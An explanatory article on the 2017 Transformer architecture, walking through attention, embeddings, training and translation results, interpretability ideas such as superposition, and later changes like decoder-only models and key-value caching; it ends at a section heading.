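# The 2017 Transformer architecture and the redesigns that make it easier to interpret

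## What the Transformer replaced and why it is hard to interpret

The Transformer is a neural network design for processing text, and it underlies most large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), where it trained faster and translated better than earlier systems. Its inner workings are hard to follow, so some researchers analyse ordinary Transformers after training, while others change the design to make the trained model easier to understand.

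### Tokens, weights and training

Before a language model can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In an example headline from *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud", while "over" and "seat" stay whole. Splitting words this way lets a model handle a rare name that has no vocabulary entry of its own. The first English–German Transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, shared between the two languages.

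Every token in the vocabulary has a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the basic 2017 model). Each layer takes the vectors at all positions in the text and produces a new vector for each position, which the next layer takes as input. Most of the arithmetic consists of weighted sums of the old numbers, often followed by a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers in these sums are called weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The basic 2017 model had 65 million weights and a larger version had 213 million. The numbers computed from each input are called activations, and they change with every sentence.

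Training starts from random weights. At the top of the stack, the model uses the vector at each position to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures the error and is high when the true next token received a low probability. An optimisation algorithm works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly. Vaswani and colleagues repeated this 100,000 times for the basic model, each time on a batch with roughly 25,000 tokens in each language. A translation model predicts the next token of the translation from the source sentence and the words already written. A general language model predicts the next token of any text from the tokens before it. No person decides what an individual weight is for in either kind of model.

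### One word after another

Most of the strongest translation systems before 2017 were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network goes through a sentence in order and carries along a vector called the hidden state, which it updates at every word:

$$h_t = \mathrm{sigm}(W^{hx}x_t + W^{hh}h_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous word, the two $W$s are tables of weights, and sigm is a function that maps each number to the range 0 to 1. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used two networks of this family to translate English into French. The first compressed the English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and the second produced the French from them.

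This design had trouble connecting distant words because information from an early word had to survive every later update. Sutskever and colleagues found that feeding in the English sentence backwards raised their BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human reference translations, from 25.9 to 30.6. They had no complete explanation, but thought the reversal helped by putting the first English words right next to the first French ones.

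Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-size summary was a bottleneck. Their model instead kept one vector for each source word. For each word of the translation, it used a method now called attention, which averages those vectors and gives more weight to the source words most relevant at that point. Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. It also dealt with both weaknesses that *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models* (Chaudhari, Mithal and colleagues, 2020) identifies in the older design, which lost information by using a single vector and had no way to match output words with source words.

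The recurrent network was still there, though, and its state at word 50 depends on its state at word 49. Even a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once therefore has to process the words one at a time. Wu and colleagues, whose production system at Google had eight layers for reading and eight for writing, spread the layers over several processors so that each could start before the one below had finished. To keep this overlap, they read the sentence in both directions only in the bottom layer, because a higher layer reading from right to left would have to wait for the layer below to finish the whole sentence.

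Convolutional networks avoided the waiting in another way, by computing each position from a small window of neighbours, for all positions at once. Information from distant words is then combined only after several layers. In the translation model of *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017), six layers with windows five words wide let each output depend on 25 words. In general, linking the two ends of an $n$-word sentence with windows of width $k$ takes $(n-1)/(k-1)$ layers, rounded up (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2016, *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation*), so a 50-word sentence needs 13 layers with windows of width five.

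The Transformer drops recurrence and convolution. In each layer, an attention step called self-attention lets every position draw directly on the other positions in the same text. When the model generates text, a position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with the alternatives for a text of $n$ tokens with $d$ numbers per vector. The entries below give growth rates and omit constant factors.

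| Layer type | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two positions | Arithmetic per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | $n$ | $n$ | $n \cdot d^2$ |
| Convolutional, window $k$ | constant | $n/k$, or $\log_k n$ if the windows skip positions | $k \cdot n \cdot d^2$ |
| Self-attention | constant | constant | $n^2 \cdot d$ |

Path length matters because the training signal travels back along the same path, and dependencies are harder to learn over long paths. The last column shows how much arithmetic each type of layer needs. For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of a recurrent layer, but it loses this advantage once the text has more tokens than each vector has numbers.

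The basic Transformer scored 27.3 BLEU on English–German translation after twelve hours of training on eight processors. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that this took about a seventh of the computation used to train the best single model of Wu and colleagues, which scored 24.6. The gain in parallelism is mainly in training, when the correct translation is already known and the model can predict all of its tokens at once. A Transformer still generates new text one token at a time.

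"Attention Is All You Need" mentions interpretability only as a side benefit of self-attention, which "could yield more interpretable models" because one can see which words each position draws on.

### Having every weight without understanding the model

Anyone with a copy of a trained Transformer can print all its weights and recompute every activation. This complete record of the arithmetic doesn't show which numbers stand for what, or which of the millions of multiplications mattered for a particular answer.

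Transformers are hard to interpret partly because the coordinates of a vector can be arbitrary. Suppose a word has the two-number vector (5, 0) and the next layer multiplies it by the weights (2, 0), which gives 5 × 2 = 10. If we rotate both by the same angle, the vector becomes (3, 4), the weights become (1.2, 1.6), and the result is still 3.6 + 6.4 = 10. The model behaves the same, but information that was in one number is now spread over two. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) show in *Toy Models of Superposition* that multiplying all word vectors by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. They therefore look for meaning in directions, and they use the word feature for a property of the input that a network represents, such as a mention of a certain famous person. That each feature has its own direction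 is a hypothesis, for which they cite a fair amount of evidence from word vectors and image models.

Neurons, the hidden units inside the feed-forward part of each layer, look more promising. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' activations would change the computation. This somewhat encourages features to line up with neurons during training. Researchers have found neurons in image models that respond to curves and little else. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and Elhage and colleagues report that neurons with a single clear meaning seem rare in large language models. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation of polysemanticity to 2013 work on image models, which found single neurons no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

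Superposition, the storage of more features than a vector has dimensions, is a likely cause of polysemanticity, but either can occur without the other. If a network stores two features along the diagonals of two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic even though each feature could have had its own neuron. Superposition can also occur in word vectors, which have no neurons.

A small case shows how it works. Take three features, A, B and C, and only two dimensions. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows:

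$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A set of features is stored as the sum of their arrows. Reading a feature back means multiplying the stored vector by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adding the products. An arrow read against itself gives 1, but against either of the others it gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, so reading one feature always picks up some of the other two.

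| Features present | Stored vector | Readings of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the interference is negative and ReLU removes it, so the reading is exact. When A and B are both present, each appears at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the stored vector is the same as for an empty input.

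How well this works depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then two or more coincide in about 0.7% of inputs, and errors occur only in those. Giving A and B an axis each and leaving out C would lose C in all of the 5% of inputs that contain it. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to see which arrangement they would learn. The networks compressed a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstructed the list, with a ReLU at the end. They kept the most important features on separate axes and dropped the rest when features were frequent, but represented more features than they had dimensions when features were rare. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the triangle above.

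Five features in two dimensions form a pentagon, in which neighbouring arrows interfere positively by about 0.3. ReLU doesn't remove positive interference, so the trained networks added a small negative constant before the ReLU to cancel it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same kind of network, states that arrows can stay at right angles as long as there are no more represented features than dimensions, and must overlap beyond that. In large spaces the overlap can be slight, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a vector of 512 numbers could in principle hold far more than 512 features.

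If real models use superposition, a single neuron represents a blend of features, and a single weight takes part in many unrelated computations. But Elhage and colleagues studied tiny networks with synthetic data, and they write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". For language models, superposition is best treated as a well-motivated hypothesis that many interpretable designs rely on.

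### Post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability

Post-hoc interpretability uses separate tools to analyse a finished model as it is. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers also look for circuits, which are subsets of the model's units and connections that they propose as the mechanisms of particular behaviours. In an ablation, they replace an activation with zero or its average to see what depended on it. The worry with any of these methods is faithfulness, or how closely the explanation matches the model's actual computation.

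Intrinsic interpretability means building transparency into a model's architecture or training. In the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (April 2026) require what they call causal necessity, meaning that the readable parts must lie on the path that produces the output, so that a change to them directly changes the output. A model that first scores a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those scores alone meets this requirement. A sparse autoencoder fitted to a finished model does not, because the model runs without it, and editing one of its features has no effect on the output until someone writes the result back into the model's activations.

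Gao and colleagues group the intrinsic designs under five principles. Functional transparency means using operations with a clear mathematical meaning. Concept alignment means making internal variables match human concepts. Representational decomposability means using separate parts of the vector space for separate factors. Explicit modularization means using distinct modules and making the choice among them visible. Latent sparsity induction means training the model so that most weights or activations are at or near zero.

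The boundary is less sharp than the test suggests. Some designs maintain performance by adding a side channel that carries information around the readable part. Gao and colleagues still count these designs as intrinsic, while granting that they give up some fidelity. Such a model could pass the test even if its output depended mostly on the side channel. The neurons of an ordinary Transformer also lie on the computation path, and changing them changes the output. They lack readability, but the survey offers no agreed measure of it. Evaluations mostly use proxies such as sparsity or modularity, and Gao and colleagues concede that a sparse model's features may still be polysemantic.

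## The 2017 architecture, step by step

The 2017 Transformer consists of an encoder, which turns the source sentence into one vector per token, and a decoder, which uses those vectors to generate the translation one token at a time. Each is a stack of six layers that have the same structure but separate weights. The dimensions below are for the base English–German translation model.

Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a blog post about the design he co-invented, uses the example sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". In German, "bank" is "Ufer" if it means a shore and "Bank" if it means a financial institution, so the right translation depends on "river", four words later. If each of the nine words is one token, the encoder carries nine vectors of 512 numbers from layer to layer. Together they form a matrix $X$, a table with nine rows and 512 columns (9 × 512). Multiplying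 $X$ by a 512 × 64 matrix of weights turns each row into 64 new numbers, each a weighted sum of the old 512.

### Embeddings and positions

The embedding matrix $E$ holds one row of 512 weights for each of the roughly 37,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The model takes the row for each token, multiplies it by the square root of 512 (about 22.6) and adds a vector that depends only on the position:

$$x_{pos} = \sqrt{512}\; E_t + PE_{pos}$$

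Here $t$ is the token at position $pos$, and all three vectors are 1 × 512. Without the position vector, shuffling the nine words would shuffle the encoder's nine output vectors in the same way and leave their contents unchanged.

The position vector consists of 256 pairs of sines and cosines, with $i$ running from 0 to 255:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right)$$

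Each pair is a point that moves around a circle at its own speed as the position increases. The fastest pair is (0, 1) at position 0, (0.84, 0.54) at position 1 and (0.91, −0.42) at position 2, and it completes a circle about every 6.3 positions. The slowest pair takes roughly 60,000 positions.

Vaswani and colleagues chose these functions because a shift by $k$ positions has the same effect everywhere in the sentence. For a pair with speed $\omega$,

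$$\sin(\omega(pos+k)) = \cos(\omega k)\,\sin(\omega\, pos) + \sin(\omega k)\,\cos(\omega\, pos)$$

and a similar identity holds for the cosine. The multipliers depend on $k$ but not on $pos$, so one fixed matrix can turn the vector for any position into the vector for the position $k$ places later. They hypothesised that this would make it easy for the model to learn to attend by relative position, for instance to the previous word. They also thought that sinusoids might work on sentences longer than any in the training data.

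The paper gives no reason for the factor $\sqrt{512}$. The factor enlarges the token's own vector relative to the position vector. The position vector's length is always 16, because each of its 256 sine-cosine pairs contributes $\sin^2 + \cos^2 = 1$ to the squared length.

### One attention step

Self-attention is the step in which "bank" can take in information from "river". Each attention head multiplies $X$ by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for every position:

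$$Q = XW^Q, \qquad K = XW^K, \qquad V = XW^V$$

Each weight matrix is 512 × 64, so $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are 9 × 64. The query of one position and the key of another together determine how much the one draws on the other. The value is the information that it receives. The full formula is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the key size, 64 in the base model. The product $QK^T$ is a 9 × 9 table of scores, one for each pair of positions. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, which means multiplying them number by number and adding the products. Softmax then turns each row of scores $s_1, \dots, s_9$ into positive weights that sum to 1:

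$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

Multiplying the 9 × 9 table of weights by the 9 × 64 matrix $V$ gives each position a weighted average of all nine values.

Attention can be computed by hand for a small case with three positions, keys of size 4 and values of size 2. Let the query be (1, 1, 1, 1). Before the softmax, we divide the raw scores by the square root of the key size, $\sqrt{4} = 2$.

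| Position | Key | Raw score | Halved | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The output is

$$0.665\,(1,0) + 0.245\,(0,1) + 0.090\,(1,1) = (0.755,\ 0.335)$$

Without the halving, the weights would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and position 1 would dominate much more.

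The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps this concentration from growing with the key size. Suppose the components of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product $q_i k_i$ then also has mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of independent terms add up, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(q \cdot k) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_k} \mathrm{Var}(q_i k_i) = d_k$$

With $d_k = 64$, scores have a standard deviation of 8, and dividing by 8 brings it back to 1.

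Large scores are a problem for training. A softmax weight $w$ responds to its own score at a rate of $w(1-w)$, which is close to zero when $w$ is close to 0 or 1. If a head chooses between two positions whose scores differ by 1, the larger weight is 0.73 and the rate is 0.20. If the scores differ by 8, the weight is 0.9997 and the rate is 0.0003, so the training signal is nearly 600 times weaker. Vaswani and colleagues only "suspect" that this is why scaling helps. They cite an earlier comparison in which unscaled dot products did worse at large key sizes than additive attention, the method of Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, which computes each score with a small neural network. They preferred the dot product because it is much faster in practice. The independence assumption fits best at the start of training, since training teaches the model to match certain queries with certain keys.

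One head produces a single weighted average per position, which blurs together whatever it reads from different places. The base model therefore runs eight heads side by side in each attention step, each with its own three weight matrices:

$$\mathrm{MultiHead}(X) = \mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1, \dots, \mathrm{head}_8)\,W^O$$

Each head outputs a 9 × 64 matrix. The model joins the eight outputs side by side into a 9 × 512 matrix and multiplies it by the 512 × 512 matrix $W^O$. Having several heads means that one could fetch information about "river" for "bank" while another fetches information about "arrived". Because each head works with only 64 numbers per position, eight heads need about as much arithmetic as one head of size 512.

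### The rest of the encoder layer

Each encoder layer has two sub-layers, self-attention and a feed-forward layer. The model adds the output of each sub-layer to its input and then normalises the sum:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$$

The addition is a residual connection. It means that "bank" keeps the vector it had and the sub-layer contributes a change to it, for which both vectors must have 512 numbers. Harvard NLP's *The Annotated Transformer*, a line-by-line implementation of the paper, writes out layer normalization as

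$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = a \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon} + b$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 512 numbers in $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vectors $a$ and $b$ hold 512 weights each, and $\odot$ means multiplication number by number. When the weights in $a$ and $b$ have their starting values of 1 and 0, the vectors (1, 1, 5, 5) and (10, 10, 50, 50) both become (−1, −1, 1, 1), which removes their difference in overall size. The 2017 design normalises after each addition. Harvard NLP's code instead normalises the input of each sub-layer "for code simplicity", and many later models use the same order.

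The feed-forward layer transforms each position on its own:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ is 512 × 2,048 and $b_1$ has 2,048 numbers, so the layer first maps the vector to 2,048 neurons. The ReLU function, which takes the maximum of each value and 0, then sets negative values to 0. $W_2$ is 2,048 × 512 and $b_2$ has 512 numbers, which returns the vector to its original size of 512. The layer applies the same weights to each of the nine positions separately, so it can use information about "river" at the position of "bank" only after attention has moved it there.

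After six such layers, the encoder's output is again a 9 × 512 matrix. It stays fixed while the decoder writes the translation.

### The decoder and the output layer

Suppose the decoder has written "Ich kam am" ("I arrived at the") and is about to predict the next token. Its input is a start marker followed by these three tokens, which the embedding and position steps turn into a 4 × 512 matrix. Each decoder layer has three sub-layers, each again ending with an addition and a normalization.

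The first step is masked self-attention, which works as in the encoder except that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The mask is needed during training, when the decoder processes the whole correct translation at once, shifted by one position so that the model must predict the next token at each position. Without the mask, the model could copy that token from the next position.

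The model enforces the mask by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax. If position 3 were forbidden in the worked example, the scores would be 2, 1 and −∞, and the weights 0.731, 0.269 and 0. *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (Soydaner, 2022) describes the mask as multiplying the hidden embeddings by zero, but this wouldn't fully block a position. A key of zeros gives a score of 0, and in the example a score of 0 still received 9% of the weight.

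In encoder–decoder attention, each head's queries come from the decoder and are 4 × 64, while its keys and values come from the encoder's output and are each 9 × 64, so the table of scores is 4 × 9. At the last position, where the model must choose between "Ufer" and "Bank", a head can use the encoder's vector for "bank", which may already include information from "river". This attention has no mask because the whole source sentence is available from the start.

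The feed-forward layer has the same form as in the encoder. After six layers, the output layer multiplies the vector $y$ at the last position by the transposed embedding matrix and applies softmax:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(y\,E^T)$$

Multiplying $y$ (1 × 512) by $E^T$ (512 × 37,000) gives one logit for each token, and the softmax converts these logits into probabilities. Each token's logit is the dot product of $y$ with that token's row of $E$. The encoder's input, the decoder's input and the output layer all use $E$, but only the two inputs multiply it by $\sqrt{512}$.

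Vaswani and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the four best partial translations at every step and extends each of them, rather than taking only the most probable token each time. They capped the translation at 50 tokens more than the source sentence.

### Counting the weights

Most of the base model's weights are in its attention, feed-forward and embedding matrices. In each attention sub-layer, the query matrices of the eight heads have 512 × 512 weights in total. The key matrices have the same total, as do the value matrices, and $W^O$ is also 512 × 512. The encoder has six attention sub-layers and the decoder has twelve.

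| Part | Weights in each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer | 2 × 512 × 2,048 | 12 | 25.2 million |
| Attention sub-layer | 4 × 512 × 512 | 18 | 18.9 million |
| Embedding matrix | 37,000 × 512 | 1 | 18.9 million |

The normalization weights and the feed-forward vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ add less than 0.1 million, for a total of 63 million. Vaswani and colleagues report 65 million and don't break the figure down, so the remaining 2 million are unexplained. For the larger model, which doubles both vector sizes and the number of heads, the same count gives 214 million, while the reported figure is 213 million.

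The feed-forward layers hold about 40% of the weights, more than attention does, in spite of the paper's title.

### Training

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and 36 million English–French pairs. On the same eight processors, each training step took 0.4 seconds for the base model and one second for the big model. The big model trained for 300,000 steps, which took three and a half days.

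The optimisation algorithm, Adam, adapts the size of each weight's change to the recent history of that weight's training signal. An overall learning rate multiplies all these changes, and it followed a fixed schedule:

$$\mathrm{rate} = 512^{-0.5} \cdot \min(\mathrm{step}^{-0.5},\ \mathrm{step} \cdot 4000^{-1.5})$$

The learning rate rises linearly to about 0.0007 over the first 4,000 steps. It then falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number, reaching a fifth of its peak at step 100,000.

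Two techniques discouraged the model from memorising its training data. During training, dropout set a random tenth of the numbers to zero in each sub-layer's output and in the sums of embeddings and position vectors. Label smoothing lowered the correct token's target probability from 100% to about 90% and spread the rest over the vocabulary. The final base model used the average of the last five saved copies of its weights, and the big model used the average of the last twenty.

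### Translation results

The main results are BLEU scores. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, explain how BLEU compares a translation with one or more human reference translations. It counts how many of the translation's single words also occur in a reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The four proportions $p_1$ to $p_4$ are combined in a geometric mean:

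$$\mathrm{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right)$$

Papers usually multiply the result by 100. A repeated word earns credit only up to the number of times it occurs in a reference. The factor $BP$ penalizes short translations. It equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and $\exp(1 - r/c)$ otherwise, where $r$ is the reference length and $c$ is the translation length.

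Suppose the reference is "she sold the house last year" and the system writes "she sold the house this year". The proportions are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and the score is 54, although only one word is wrong. If the system had stopped after "she sold the house", every proportion would be 1 and the penalty would reduce the score to 61. Real evaluations pool the counts over a whole test set, so such oddities matter less. Papineni and colleagues found that BLEU had a correlation of 0.99 with English speakers' ratings of translations from Chinese, but they compared only three machine systems and two human translators.

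The table compares the Transformer with earlier systems. The mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained models. The computation columns give the estimated number of arithmetic operations in training.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Computation, German | Computation, French |
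|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (Wu and colleagues) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional (Gehring and colleagues) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Convolutional ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 or 41.0 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

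On English–German, the big model beat the best earlier ensemble by 2 points. It took about as much computation as the recurrent system and more than twice as much as the single convolutional model, so only the base model saved much computation on that task. On English–French, the big model needed about a fifth of the computation of the best earlier single model. The base model scored below every other system in the table. These computation figures are rough, because Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of processors and an assumed speed for each.

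The big model's English–French score differs between versions of the paper. The conference proceedings version has 41.0 throughout, while an expanded version has 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. Only the higher score would beat the best earlier ensemble. The text reports a win only over single models on this task, which fits the lower score.

Even without such discrepancies, small differences in BLEU between papers mean little. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's output using several common ways of splitting text into words. The score varied by 0.8 points for English–German and 1.8 for German–English. He couldn't determine which settings the Transformer paper had used. The paper's English–German test set also exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences. The big model's 2-point lead on English–German is probably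 larger than these effects, but the base model's 0.9-point lead over the best ensemble may not be.

The training data may also have differed. The convolutional model was trained on the 2014 release of the English–German data. *Attention Is All You Need* names the same release for the Transformer, but *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Transformer's data came from a 2016 release.

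Other groups reproduced the results. Ott and colleagues rebuilt the big model and matched its score of 26.4 on the development set, the sentences used to compare settings before the final test. *Learning Source Phrase Representations for Neural Machine Translation* (2020), which kept close to the 2017 settings, reports 28.49 for English–German and 41.36 for English–French with the big model. Its base model reached 27.38 and 39.34, improving on the original base model's weak French result by more than a point. With much larger batches, Ott and colleagues raised the big model's scores to 29.3 and 43.2, but the same French translations scored 41.4 when they used Post's standardised tool.

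The expanded version of the paper also shows that the design was useful beyond translation with little adjustment. It tests the Transformer on parsing, the task of dividing a sentence into nested phrases. A four-layer Transformer trained on only about 40,000 sentences scored 91.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly proposed phrases. Training on about 17 million additional sentences raised its score to 92.7. The best earlier system in the comparison, a specialised parser called the Recurrent Neural Network Grammar, scored 93.3.

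### Changing one part at a time

Vaswani and colleagues also trained variants of the base model and tested them on the English–German development set. Perplexity, the second measure below, is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Variant | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
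| Base model: 6 layers, 8 heads, key size 64 | 25.8 | 4.92 |
| 1 head, key size 512 | 24.9 | 5.29 |
| 4 heads, key size 128 | 25.5 | 5.00 |
| 16 heads, key size 32 | 25.8 | 4.91 |
| 32 heads, key size 16 | 25.4 | 5.01 |
| 8 heads, key size 32 | 25.4 | 5.01 |
| 8 heads, key size 16 | 25.1 | 5.16 |
| 2 layers in each stack | 23.7 | 6.11 |
| 8 layers in each stack | 25.5 | 4.88 |
| 1,024 neurons per feed-forward layer | 25.4 | 5.12 |
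| 4,096 neurons per feed-forward layer | 26.2 | 4.75 |
| No dropout | 24.6 | 5.77 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 | 4.67 |
| Learned position vectors | 25.7 | 4.92 |

With a single head, the model scores 0.9 BLEU lower than the best setting at the same amount of computation. Too many heads also lower the score, but small keys may be the cause. The 32-head variant has keys of only 16 numbers, and keys of that size lower the score with eight heads too. Vaswani and colleagues concluded from the key-size results that judging how well a query matches a key is difficult, and that a more sophisticated function than the dot product might do better.

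Replacing the sinusoids with position vectors learned in training made almost no difference on this test. The idea that sinusoids would help with longer sentences went untested. Label smoothing trains the model to be less certain, which made perplexity worse, but it raised BLEU by 0.5. With the eight-layer model, too, one measure improved while the other got worse.

Each variant has one reported score and no margin of error, so gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 are weak evidence that one variant is better than another. No variant removes the residual connections, layer normalization, the feed-forward layers or the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so the paper doesn't show how much performance a redesign would lose by dropping one of them.

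### The attention pictures

The suggestion that self-attention could make models more interpretable is based on pictures of attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues drew the words of a sentence twice and connected them with lines, darker where the weight is larger. They write that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks" and that many seem to follow the sentence's grammar and meaning.

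The examples of attention heads in "Attention Is All You Need" all come from the fifth of the encoder's six layers. In one sentence, many heads at the word "making" give weight to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In another, two heads at the word "its" focus sharply on a few words, apparently identifying what "its" refers to. Two other heads show patterns that seem related to sentence structure.

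Uszkoreit went further and presented such pictures as a way to see how information travels through the network. He compared two English sentences in which "it" refers to an animal in one and a street in the other. The two nouns have different genders in French, so "it" has to be translated with a different pronoun in each sentence, and the Transformer translated both correctly. In one of the eight heads between the fifth and sixth layers, the attention weights for "it" were higher on the animal in the first sentence and on the street in the second. Uszkoreit wrote that this "sheds some light on how the network made the decision".

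These examples show that some heads have patterns a person can recognise. But the inventors picked them by hand from a model with 144 heads in its 18 attention sub-layers, and they didn't report how many heads had no such pattern. They also didn't change the weights at "it" to see whether the French pronoun would change. Researchers have since disputed whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

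## How the baseline has changed since 2017

In papers that compare a redesign with "the Transformer", the baseline is usually a single stack of layers that predicts the next token of any text, and seldom the 2017 translation model. This baseline is often modelled on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The large language models of 2026 differ even more from the 2017 model, mainly because of changes that reduce the computing resources needed to process long texts.

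### From two stacks to one

The 2017 model needs an encoder because translation involves two texts. A general language model has only one. In Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the loss for a text of $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The masked decoder already computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. A decoder-only model therefore drops the encoder and the encoder–decoder attention, leaving each layer with masked self-attention and a feed-forward network. Any text can serve as training data, since each token is the correct prediction for the position before it.

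A decoder-only model can still translate if the German follows the English in the same text. But the vector at each English word can no longer draw on later words. In "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", the vector at "bank" can't use "river". The model can still use both words when it chooses between "Ufer" and "Bank", because it makes that choice at a position after the whole English sentence.

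The mask also reduces the computation needed to generate text. It keeps the vectors at earlier positions unchanged when a token is added, so software can store the keys and values of past tokens in a key–value cache and compute only those of the new token. Without the mask, each new token would change the vectors at all earlier positions, and the model would have to recompute them.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, revives the word "encoder" with a different meaning. Its model has a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder, but both are masked and work on the same text. The upper 20 layers compute their keys and values for distant tokens from the output of layer 20, so most of a prompt can skip the upper layers. This nearly halves the computation needed to read the prompt.

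### Sharing keys and values

The cache grows with every token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its size for one layer of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. With 32 heads of size 128 and a text of about 32,000 tokens, ordinary attention stores 268 million numbers per layer. A model with 32 such layers would need 16 GiB for one text of that length.

| Type of layer | Memory per layer |
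|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 32 sets of keys and values | 512 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 sets | 128 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention, last 4,096 tokens only | 16 MiB |
| Linear attention (Gated DeltaNet) | 1.05 MiB |

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. With 32 heads and 8 sets, each set serves four heads, and the key-value cache shrinks to a quarter of its size. Each head has its own queries, so the four can still attend to different positions, but they match their queries against the same keys and average the same values. Multi-query attention uses one set for all heads. Latent attention instead stores one short vector per token, and every head computes its keys and values from it.

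*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a still more compact scheme, in which all heads share a single vector of 512 numbers as both key and value. The larger of its two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 128 heads.

### Rotary positions

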